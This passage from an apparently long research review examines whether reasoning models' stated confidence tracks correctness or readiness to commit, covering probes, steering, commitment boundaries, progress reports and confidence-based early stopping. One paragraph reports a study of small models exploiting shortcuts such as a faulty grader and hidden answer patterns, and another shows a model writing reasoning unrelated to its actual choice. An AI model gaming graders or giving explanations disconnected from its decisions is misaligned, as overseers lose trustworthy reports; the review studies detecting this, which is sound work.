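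The pattern also held in four reasoning models: Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B with thinking on. Across four benchmarks, the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of 16 points. Each model's trace was in its context both when it rated its confidence and when it chose whether to commit. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" in the trace could therefore have lowered both the confidence rating and the chance of committing, which would strengthen the link between them.

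### A calibrated model can show the same gap

Both readings can be true, because a sensible reasoner commits when its answer is probably right. Even a confidence score that only estimates correctness can predict commitment much better than it predicts correctness.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, reporting 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence on 100 questions each, and is perfectly calibrated, so it gets 60, 70, 80 and 90 of them right. It then abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 100%, but correctness with an AUROC of only 67%, because right and wrong answers often have the same confidence. This 33-point gap is about twice the median in Kumaran's reasoning models.

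Kumaran acknowledges this problem and uses a further test to separate the two explanations. The test subtracts from each confidence rating whatever the answer probability can predict, then checks what the remainder predicts. The remainder should predict nothing if the rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness, but it should still predict abstention if the rating also contains something specific to commitment.

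In the models without reasoning, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 64% and correctness with a median of 49%, about chance. The ten-phrase ratings showed this pattern in all eight combinations of model and dataset. So part of the reported confidence affects whether the model commits to an answer but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

That something could still be a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose a model overestimates its knowledge of football. It reports 90% confidence on football questions and keeps its answers, although its accuracy and answer probabilities are no higher than usual. The remainder would then predict commitment and not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model was estimating its chance of being right, but badly. The test assumes that errors in the estimate affect the report but not the decision, although nothing prevents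 them from affecting both. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, and describes the reports as "behaviour-facing", not as lacking information about correctness.

The test is weaker still for reasoning models, whose answer probabilities are less dependable. In four of seven combinations, their reported confidence predicted correctness better than the answer probability did. Kumaran therefore subtracted actual correctness as well, and the remaining confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But the calibrated model in the example above would pass this test too, because its confidence would still predict abstention perfectly with correctness subtracted.

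### Where the reported number comes from

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's hidden states at the token just after its answer, before the model saw the question about abstaining. A probe at that token predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 94%, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 66%. At the end of the original question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were only 68% and 53%. Most of the information about the later choice therefore appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

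The gap between 94% and 66% is less informative than it looks, because the model's hidden states can contain whatever determines its own choice, while whether the answer is right depends on facts the model may not have. More surprisingly, the hidden states fell into two clusters instead of forming a continuous range. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the cases, and the model went on to abstain in 15.3%. Whether the model would stand by its answer seems to have been largely determined before it was asked.

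Earlier work by the same group, which Kumaran cites, found that the hidden state just after the answer helps produce the confidence the model later reports. Together, these results suggest that the model evaluates its answer soon after giving it, and that both the reported confidence and the decision to commit draw on this evaluation.

Part of the evaluation exists even before the model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, hidden states at the last token before Gemma 3 27B's answer explained 39% of the variance in its reported confidence and 58% of the variance in its answer probability. The explained portions were mostly distinct. Across the study's four models, none of which used long reasoning, reported confidence and answer probability had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the two together predicted abstention better than either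 alone. A model's reported confidence therefore doesn't seem to be simply a readout of its answer probability.

Both studies also used steering. *Causal Evidence* found a direction that separated questions where Gemma 3 strongly preferred an answer over abstaining from questions where it preferred one only slightly. Steering along this direction changed the abstention rate from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the model's threshold for answering. But the confidence measure included the probability of the "abstain" option, which is nearly the same as the outcome, so the 67% isn't strong evidence that confidence came first.

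Kumaran took the direction for reported confidence in Gemma 4 and removed its overlap with the direction for answer probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the resulting direction made it abstain more often. Steering along the answer-probability direction, with the overlap also removed, changed the abstention rate too, so both kinds of confidence can influence the decision to abstain. In Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate, so the evidence for an effect specific to reported confidence comes from only one model.

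These steering and probing experiments all used short answers to multiple-choice questions. A reasoning model reaches its answer after thousands of tokens and may write it several times along the way, so it may form and revise its evaluation of that answer differently.

### One answer, proposed again and again

Cheng and colleagues studied those repeated answers in 9,424 traces from three reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

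| | Olmo 3 32B Think | Qwen3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with only one distinct answer | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Average proposals in those traces | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Average proposals in all traces | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Overall, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. The average trace had about eight proposals, a figure raised by traces in which the model changed its answer, which had many more. The repetition doesn't seem to come from difficulty. In traces with only one answer, all three models made more proposals on GSM8K's grade-school problems than on graduate-level science questions (for Qwen3, an average of 7.0 versus 4.1).

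The researchers asked the model for a confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal and compared it with whether the model stopped there or kept reasoning. If reported confidence reflects readiness to stop, it should be clearly higher at the last proposal than at earlier ones. The rank correlation was only 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within traces. Both are well under half of what a perfect predictor would have scored, which was 0.59 and 0.57 because most proposals aren't the last one.

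The correlations between confidence and stopping were 0.01 and 0.13 in traces that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 0.21 and 0.26 in traces that ended with a right one. Confidence was therefore less informative about stopping when the answer was wrong, which is when a warning would have been most useful. A model can evidently stop without being confident, since some traces ended in something like resignation, with a sentence such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X".

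These correlations count against the idea that reported confidence in a long trace mainly signals that the model is about to stop. They don't contradict Kumaran's result, because a model can be willing to stand by an answer before it has finished checking it. For example, it could be ready to give a user 12:55 at its first proposal and still recheck it seven times. The correlations also fit fairly well with the idea that confidence estimates correctness. If a model proposes the same answer eight times, the answer's correctness doesn't change, so the estimate needs to rise only as far as the checks add evidence.

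### Steering confidence and steering commitment

Cheng and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to reported confidence. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the confidence question for 100 proposals with high reported confidence and for 100 with low, then subtracted the low average from the high one. They built a commitment direction in the same way from final proposals and earlier ones.

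They added or subtracted each direction and measured the change in reported confidence and in the probability that the next word after a proposal would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". The table gives the difference between adding and subtracting each direction.

| | Olmo 3 32B Think | Qwen3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, confidence direction | 59 points | 65 points | 74 points |
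| Backtracking, commitment direction | 56 points | 64 points | 81 points |
| Reported confidence (0–9), confidence direction | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Reported confidence (0–9), commitment direction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Pushing the model along the confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as pushing it along the direction built from commitment, but the commitment direction hardly changed reported confidence. If reported confidence were just a readout of commitment, pushing the model towards commitment should have raised it.

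However, the commitment direction may have captured the words around a decision instead of the decision itself. The researchers looked at which tokens the direction makes more or less likely, and found words like "However" and "But" at one end and, for Olmo, the marker that closes the thinking section at the other. Olmo's confidence direction ran from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless". So the asymmetry shows that making backtracking words less likely doesn't make the model report more confidence, but it is weaker evidence about an underlying readiness to commit.

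Two control experiments make the confidence result more convincing. High-confidence proposals tended to come later in the trace, so the direction might only have encoded position. The researchers therefore built a new direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This reduced the difference in position by 83%, but the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking. They also built a direction from proposals with a high or low probability of backtracking. It changed backtracking more than the other directions did, but barely changed reported confidence.

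Hidden states also predicted stopping better than reported confidence did in two of the models. On a test set with equal numbers of final and earlier proposals, a proposal's position along the confidence direction had a rank correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for reported confidence. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the correlation for position was zero, although steering along the same kind of direction changed backtracking more in that model than in the others. Steering along a direction can therefore have a large effect even if the direction doesn't explain when the model normally stops.

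Raising confidence also shortened the reasoning. Steering continuously from an earlier proposal onwards removed about 1,300 tokens and four proposals on average, with little effect on accuracy, while steering toward lower confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. When the researchers raised confidence gently from the start, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. That is a difference of only about six in 120 attempts, so it could be noise, though a model made confident too early would plausibly skip useful checks. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the loss.

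Adding text can also lead a model to stop reasoning. The researchers took proposals after which a model had backtracked and added a sentence stating confidence in the answer. The reasoning then ended soon afterwards more often than it did with single-token steering. But a neutral sentence had about 40% to 70% of the same effect, so much of the effect came from inserting a sentence at that point rather than from the confident wording.

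### When the answer stops changing

A model that keeps proposing the same answer may have settled on it long before the trace ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tried to find the sentence where the model settles in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. After each sentence, the researchers closed the thinking section, prompted for an answer and recorded the probability of its first token. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest single increase in that probability.

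The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace in gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. These figures cover only traces in which the model needed reasoning to answer correctly and the reasoning raised the probability by at least 50 points.

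When stopped before the boundary, models often gave an answer different from their final one, sometimes with high probability. A high probability at one stop is therefore not enough to show that the model has settled on an answer.

To check whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. They either changed numbers up to the boundary and asked for an answer at that point, or changed only numbers after the boundary and kept the full trace.

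| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before the boundary | Answer unchanged, edits after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the paper's conclusion that the later text has "little to no impact" is too strong. When half of the numbers in the later text were changed, 28% of the answers also changed, even though the trace still contained all the steps leading to the original answer.

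A phrase such as "Wait, let me recheck" doesn't show whether a model has already committed to an answer. Sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words appeared at similar rates before and after the commitment boundary, and none of the words became consistently more or less common across all three models.

Reported confidence could reasonably still change after the boundary. If a model rechecks 12:55 by a second method and gets 12:55 again, the answer stays the same but is more likely to be right. According to the study, later steps may serve to calibrate the model's confidence, which the study's forced answers wouldn't reveal. Asking the model to rate its confidence before and after the boundary would show whether the rating jumps when the answer settles or rises later as checks succeed.

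### Confidence that rises too early

If a model settles on an answer before working out the problem, the rest of the trace may simply justify that answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such traces contain more mistakes. They stopped traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at eleven evenly spaced points, sampled several answers at each, and measured the share that matched the model's final answer. They call this share the model's confidence, although the models never reported how sure they were.

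A trace counted as prematurely confident if the share didn't rise steadily along it, meaning that the rank correlation between the share and position in the trace was below 0.4. Another model, o3-mini, then checked for contradictions, unsupported claims and other flaws.

| Questions | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
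| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for common-sense questions and small for science and stories. For common-sense questions, it holds even among right answers, where 12.5% of the premature traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones, using a slightly stricter threshold of 0.5.

In one question, James thought of criminal justice as a computer program, and the model had to choose which idea he might not like. It wrote in its trace that James would probably favour "control model", but it chose "manual". At every point in the trace, including before any reasoning, at least 92% of the forced answers were "manual", so the model's choice seems to have been independent of the argument it wrote.

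One weakness of the classification is that a rank correlation doesn't depend on how high the share of forced answers matching the final one is. If that share stays at only 30% throughout, the trace counts as premature, although the model looks undecided. Some of the flawed traces could be of this kind. A flat, high share can also be reasonable if the model already knows the answer.

Gai and colleagues also trained models to avoid the pattern. They measured the share of forced answers that were correct at six points and subtracted a penalty from the training reward:

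$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} c_k w_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

where *c* is the share of correct answers at each point and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η at 1, a trace that goes from 0% to 100% in equal steps has a penalty of −0.7, which is a bonus. A trace that gives the right answer at every point has a penalty of 0.

On a hard version of Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, the bonus raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 19% to 61% and cut the share of flawed traces from 94% to 46%. The bonus also rewards failed attempts for getting closer to the right answer, which could explain some of the gain. When the researchers applied it only to successful attempts, accuracy still improved by 24 points. On science questions, three Qwen3 models gained 3 to 6 points.

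They also found that larger Qwen3 models settled earlier on science questions even before this training, and took this as a sign that the problem grows with model size. But larger models have also learned more of the answers, so early agreement may partly reflect that knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues directly compared forced answers with self-reports in small instruction-tuned models that took shortcuts on mathematics problems. They tested three shortcuts: the faulty grader that accepted multiples of five, an explicit hint ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…") and a hidden pattern in which the question's number was the answer. After each step, they prompted the model for an answer and measured how concentrated the probabilities were. This detected shortcuts with an AUROC of 78% for the explicit hint, 87% for the hidden pattern and 90% for the faulty grader.

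The model's stated confidence did almost as well for the explicit hint, at 76%, but scored only 41% for the hidden pattern. For the faulty grader, it again did no better than guessing. Asking whether the answer would pass a checker scored 28% for the explicit hint, so the model tended to give answers taken from the professor a lower chance of passing. A model can therefore settle on an answer early without reporting high confidence in it. The evidence that early confidence signals flawed reasoning comes mainly from forced answers, so it doesn't justify treating a stated "95%" early in a trace as a warning.

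### Changing the cost of a mistake

Kumaran's subtraction test can't distinguish readiness to commit from a bad estimate of correctness, but changing the penalty for a wrong answer could. Suppose a reasoning model has just proposed 12:55 as a train's arrival time. A researcher makes two copies of the trace, adding to one that a wrong answer loses no points and to the other that it loses ten times the points a right answer earns. In each copy, the researcher asks the model how likely 12:55 is to be right and whether to submit it. The higher penalty should make the model less willing to submit. Its stated probability should stay the same if it estimates correctness, since the penalty doesn't affect when the train arrives, but should fall if it reflects readiness to commit.

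Existing studies come close to testing whether a model's reported confidence changes when it is told to be more cautious about answering. *Causal Evidence* told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose. But the reported confidence used in the analysis came from an earlier prompt that didn't mention a threshold, so the threshold couldn't have affected it. Kumaran compared a cautious and a neutral abstention prompt, but only after collecting the confidence ratings.

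A time limit would also test whether confidence tracks correctness or readiness to commit. The resigned endings that Cheng and colleagues noticed suggest that a model will settle on an answer when it has reasoned for long enough, whether or not it is sure. Adding "you have only 50 tokens left" to one copy of a trace should make the model more ready to stop without giving it new evidence about the answer. If the confidence number rose in that copy, it would be tracking commitment.

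## Can a model tell how far along it is?

Reported confidence might rise along a trace just because the trace is getting long and seems nearly finished, regardless of whether the answer is correct or the model has committed to it. This is hard to test because "nearly finished" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of progress

Suppose a trace is 10,000 tokens long. The model first reaches the right answer at token 4,000, keeps it, and spends the remaining 6,000 tokens checking it. The last three columns below give invented figures for the chance of a right answer, over many runs, if we stop the model at a given token or let it continue.

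| Token | Share of the trace written | Tokens until the first correct answer | Right if stopped here | Right if it continues | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| 4,000 | 40% | 0 | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| 7,000 | 70% | 0 | 91% | 92% | 1 point |

Suppose a model has already solved the problem by token 4,000 of a 10,000-token trace. A report of "40% done" at that point is right about the length of the trace but misleading about the problem. The share written is useful to a user waiting for a reply, but a program that decides when to stop the model needs the expected gain from more reasoning. The distance to the first correct answer can only be measured with an answer key, and it is undefined if the trace never reaches a correct answer. A low expected gain suggests that more reasoning won't help, but it doesn't show that the answer is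 right, because the model may be stuck.

*AlphaOne* (2025) also distinguishes progress on the problem from the number of tokens written. It treats exact progress as intractable to measure, so it relies on an assumption about how fast different kinds of thinking advance.

The invented trace reaches its answer at a fairly typical point. *DyCon* (2026) used a judge model to find the earliest step containing the correct answer. The median was 33% of the way through the steps for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The paper treats the later steps as potentially redundant, but the model has no answer key and may have good reason to check. It may also have mentioned the right answer only as one candidate. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) avoids this problem by forcing an answer after every step and measuring commitment by when the answer stops changing.

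### Signs of progress in the hidden states

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conducted the main study of predicting what fraction of its reasoning trace a model has written so far. They released it in 2025 and revised it heavily in May 2026. In the first version, they trained probes on the hidden states of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematical reasoning model. The best probe picked the right tenth of the trace 47% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and was off by 0.8 tenths on average.

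On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, accuracy fell to about 16% and the average miss grew to about 2.9 tenths. A probe that always chose a tenth in the middle of the trace would have a smaller average miss, 2.5 tenths, though the researchers describe their result as better than random. A probe that had learned "token 9,000 is usually near the end" would fail like this on longer traces.

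They also trained a small transformer to read sequences of hidden states. It learned to count tokens, so they prevented this by giving it windows that began at random places in the trace. With 256-token windows, it still chose the correct tenth of the trace 36% of the time. However, DeepScaleR had computed the hidden states from the whole preceding trace, so they may still encode position.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) extracted a progress signal from a model's hidden states and steered the model by changing that signal during generation. This shortened the traces, in some cases by a factor of six with the same correct answer. So the signal can influence when a model finishes, although a vector that only made the end-of-thinking marker more likely would also shorten traces.

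In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues report that hidden states in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen follow a path that makes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning. If this is true of every chain, whatever its length, the hidden states must move along the path more slowly in longer chains, and the model would need some advance information about the length. However, they found the path with principal component analysis, which can produce wave-like patterns from any slow, smooth drift. Their tasks were recursive arithmetic and grade-school problems, so the result may not hold for long traces.

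### Training a model to report a percentage

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues then trained models to write their progress into the trace. They inserted the true completion percentage about every 250 tokens in mathematical traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tuned DeepScaleR on the result. The revised paper adds two Qwen3 models.

The lowest mean absolute error on mathematical traces was 0.162, or about 16 percentage points. At token 4,000 of the invented trace, where the true figure is 40%, an error of that size would produce a report of 24% or 56%. A report of 24% implies that about 12,700 tokens remain, and one of 56% implies about 3,100, when the true number is 6,000.

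In the first version of the paper, the only baseline for these reports was a random guess, with an expected error of 33 points. A model could easily beat that by always writing 50%, which would give an average error of 25 points if the reports are evenly spaced along a trace.

The revised paper uses much better baselines. One divides the number of tokens written so far by the average length of that model's traces on the same dataset. Another extends the model's previous report to the current position. The researchers trained two versions of each model, and the table shows results for the one with the lower error on mathematics. BBEH is a set of hard general reasoning tasks outside the mathematical training data.

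| Average error in points | Qwen3-0.6B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: model's reports | 28.1 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Mathematics: average length | 22.6 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Mathematics: previous report extended | 29.1 | 22.0 | 16.8 |
| BBEH: model's reports | 25.6 | 25.1 | 15.7 |
| BBEH: average length | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| BBEH: previous report extended | 26.0 | 25.7 | 15.7 |

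On mathematics, Qwen3-4B clearly beat the average-length baseline, DeepScaleR barely beat it, and the smallest model did worse than the baseline. Qwen3-4B's error was about the same on BBEH, but there the baseline did far better than the model. The traces for each BBEH task must have been very similar in length, possibly because many hit a length limit. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the lengths of finished traces, which aren't available while the model is still writing. Even so, the comparison shows that an error of 16 points can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

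A fresh report from Qwen3-4B was only 0.6 points more accurate on mathematics than extending the previous one, and no better on BBEH. So the latest stretch of reasoning rarely seems to add much to the model's estimate of how long the rest will take. The first version describes a similar pattern, in which the reported percentages rose steadily, at similar rates in short and long traces, and often went past 100%.

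The reported percentage can have little to do with progress on the problem. In one sample trace, the model has to find how many values it can get by putting parentheses into 2·3·4·5 + 1. Its reports rise from 8% to 35% while it keeps listing the same few groupings, repeatedly working out 3·4 as 24 and getting 241 instead of 121. The percentage is a forecast of length, so the rise isn't necessarily an error, but a user watching it would probably think the model was making progress.

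Reporting progress may also reduce accuracy. In the first version, DeepScaleR's accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 63% on MATH-500 but fell from 80% to 62.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The researchers had expected some loss because their hardware limited them to shorter training examples than the original model had used, so we can't attribute the whole drop to progress reporting.

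### The same beginning can have many endings

Even a perfect forecaster couldn't get the error down to zero. A model samples its next token, so the same unfinished trace could end soon or run on for a long time. In their full definition of progress, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore use the expected number of tokens still to come after token *k*:

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{k}{k + \mathbb{E}\left[|\tau|\right]}$$

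The expectation is an average over every way the trace could continue from a given point. Nobody can compute it, so the researchers label each point with the length of the one trace the model wrote.

Suppose we stop a trace at token 4,000 and continue it four times. The continuations take another 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, so the labels for the same text are 67%, 50%, 40% and 25%. The average continuation is 6,000 tokens, so the definition gives 40%. A model that reported 40% would still miss the labels by 13 percentage points on average.

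To see how much this matters, the researchers stopped real traces at various points and sampled eight continuations from each point. For DeepScaleR, progress estimated from the continuations differed from the label by about 10 points on average, and by less towards the end of the trace. That is about half of DeepScaleR's 22-point error in the table, so ambiguity explains a good part of the error but not all of it.

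Token limits add another difficulty. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a question differ in both length and answer, and that an attempt cut off by the limit has no observed completion time. Treating the limit as the end would label such a trace 100% done when it might have had another 20,000 tokens to go. Leaving these traces out would bias the data towards short ones. The paper instead keeps them as censored records, the way a medical study keeps patients who are still alive when it ends.

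### How much would more reasoning help?

You can decide whether to stop a model by estimating how much further thinking would help, without predicting how long the trace will be. *Re-FORC* (2025) trains a small forecaster to predict the expected reward after *t* more tokens of thinking, given the current trace, for different values of *t*. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the chance of being right at that point, and subtracting the current chance gives the expected gain. The forecaster makes the prediction, so the model never has to state an estimate itself.

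A simpler signal may already carry much of this information. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, collected 480 traces from Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model, on the problems of AIME 2024. Just before each "Wait", they took a copy of the trace, prompted for a trial answer, and calculated a confidence from the probabilities of the *n* tokens in that answer:

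$$c_t = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The researchers calculate this from the model's probabilities for the answer tokens, rather than from a confidence level stated in its output. They don't treat it as a calibrated probability that the answer is right.

They then scored each answer *s* = 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and subtracted the trial answer's score from that of the answer at the end of the trace:

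$$U_t = s_{\text{end}} - s_t$$

The gain is 1 if further reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average gain fell sharply as confidence rose and was close to zero at high confidence. Trial answers with higher confidence were also more often correct, but confidence was more strongly linked to whether the trial answer matched the model's eventual answer. That fits the evidence that confidence in long traces partly follows the model's commitment to an answer.

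Even so, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, and more than 10,000 in many traces.

The lower gain at high confidence may be partly because confidence tends to rise along a trace, so high-confidence points tend to come late. By the end of a trace, the trial answer and the final answer are nearly always the same, which makes the gain zero whatever the confidence. Comparing points with different confidence at the same position would separate the effects of position and confidence, but the published analysis groups the points by confidence alone.

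A low average gain also doesn't distinguish a model that is confidently right from one that is confidently wrong. Continuing wastes tokens in both cases, but if the model is wrong, stopping early only produces the wrong answer sooner.

### Stopping early on confidence

The obvious rule is to stop once confidence in the trial answer passes a threshold. DEER uses this rule, and *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* includes it as a comparison. With Nemotron-Nano-8B on competition mathematics, DEER cut token use by 20% and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 39.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it cut token use by 85% and accuracy fell from 44.2% to 17.4%. Confidence in a trial answer is evidently a much less reliable signal to stop when the answer is a whole program.

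A threshold also does nothing about traces that never become confident, and these can be the most expensive. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that correct traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Low confidence at one point isn't enough reason to give up, because the model may be exploring and could still recover. Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore adds up signs of trouble over the trace. It counts a step as unstable if

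$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is what the next confidence would be if the latest change repeated itself. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.4, so the step counts as unstable. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7, so it doesn't. Each unstable step then adds to a running score, with a weight of

$$w_i = \log\frac{T_k}{T_i} + 1$$

where *T*ᵢ is the token position of the unstable step and *T*ₖ the current position. An unstable step at token 1,000 has a weight of 1 when it happens and 3.3 by token 10,000. The program stops the model when the score gets too high, or when confidence passes a threshold that starts at about 0.9.

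Across four reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning and had a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than DEER. But much of the saving comes from stopping traces because they are long. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER also reduced the compute wasted on incorrect traces. When the researchers rescaled CoDE-Stop's weights so that long traces no longer built up higher scores, the savings almost disappeared.

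Other methods get similar savings from different signals. *The Evolution of Thought* tracks how highly the end-of-thinking marker ranks among the candidates for the next token, and reports savings of up to 44% while preserving accuracy. *Re-FORC* saves up to 24% of compute, but its baseline is a fixed token limit, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

### Early steps or late steps?

CoDE-Stop gives early steps more weight because confidence separated right from wrong traces better near the start. Later on, confidence rose in the wrong traces too. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with STEP. Instead of a plain average of the probability of the model's eventual answer, *q*ᵢ*, over the *T* steps of a multiple-choice derivation, they recommend one that gives later steps more weight:

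$$\text{Con}_{\text{temp}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i^*}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\beta i/T}$$

For a four-step derivation with probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, the plain average is 0.64. With β = 5, the weighted average is 0.88, because the last step has more weight than the other three together.

Giving more weight to early steps instead lowered the AUROC on all four datasets. But most of the benefit comes from looking at every step. Favouring late steps improved on the plain average by only 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the paper's claim that late steps carry "disproportionately more" signal is too strong.

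The two results probably don't conflict. Yu and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose derivations usually had fewer than ten steps. The end of such a derivation may correspond to the first few thousand tokens of a long trace, before the model starts rechecking. STEP also found that the very last steps add little, because by then the model is nearly certain of its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

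The scores also follow different answers. STEP follows the model's final answer, so a program needs the finished derivation to compute it and can't use it to decide when to stop. A low early STEP score may just mean that the model later changed its answer. CoDE-Stop follows the answer the model would give at each point, which a program can measure as the model generates the trace.

### What untrained models report

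The percentages came from fine-tuned models, and the researchers calculated the other signals from probabilities or hidden states. None of these signals is a report that a model gave in words without fine-tuning.

The closest test of untrained models is a small experiment in the first version of the study by Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues. They showed Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B a question, part of a trace and a few labelled examples, and asked how far along the trace was. The normalised errors were 0.73 and 0.87, compared with 0.49 for guessing the average. This suggests that a model can't easily tell how far along a trace is from its text, but the models were judging a trace in a prompt, not being interrupted while writing their own.

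Some stopping methods do ask the model a question in words. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes two prompts. In one, the model answers yes or no to whether the thinking so far is enough to solve the problem, and in the other it picks one of several confidence bands. The yes/no question is close to a question about the expected gain. Neither prompt has the model estimate how much of the trace is left.

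Reported confidence changes along the trace. Yoon and colleagues found that it became better calibrated as reasoning models went on, but they compared it with correctness, not with how much reasoning was left. The weak link that Cheng and colleagues found between reported confidence and stopping could come from position, since the proposal a model stops on is always the latest in its trace. The reports may also be too coarse to show much. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Nemotron-Nano-8B mostly reported the same few confidence values when asked partway through a trace, before any training.

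No published study appears to test whether reports from a reasoning model that hasn't been trained to give them carry information about progress beyond position in the trace. Researchers could easily test this by stopping many traces of the same problem at token 4,000, asking a copy of each what percentage of its reasoning is done, and letting the originals continue. The problem and position would be the same for every trace, so if those about to finish got higher percentages than those with 10,000 tokens to go, the reports would contain more than a token count. Asking for confidence in the answer at the same points would show whether confidence carries the same information.

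## Can training make the reports match what the hidden states encode?

A model's hidden states can contain a better estimate of whether it is right than the confidence it reports. Training can make the confidence it reports after its answer more accurate, often by a large margin. It is much less clear whether training also improves the confidence it reports during its reasoning, because most of the training methods don't target those reports.

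### A probe against the stated number

In September 2026, Xi and colleagues compared models' reported confidence with what their hidden states encode. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, asking each question ten times. Each time, the model wrote a trace, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be right, using the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They trained the probe on 10,000 separate questions, all from TriviaQA.

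The probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 27% | 44% | 7% |
| ECE of stated confidence (points) | 17.8 | 52.9 | 43.6 | 66.1 |
| ECE of the probe (points) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| AUROC of the probe, all answers | 95% | 91% | 83% | 70% |
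| AUROC of the probe, within questions | 74% | 70% | 59% | 56% |

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 10,000 graded answers, while the stated confidence was not adjusted using any. Rescaling the stated numbers with graded TriviaQA answers cut their ECE on TriviaQA to 1.3 points, slightly better than the probe's. But on the other three sets, the rescaled numbers still had an average ECE of 27.4 points, compared with 5.6 for the probe. The probe's advantage therefore shows up mainly on unfamiliar questions.

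The probe is weakest at ranking several answers to the same question, as the last row of the table shows. In both models, ranking the answers by how often the model gave them worked about as well. The probe therefore mostly detects which questions the model can answer, and is less useful for detecting whether a particular attempt went wrong.

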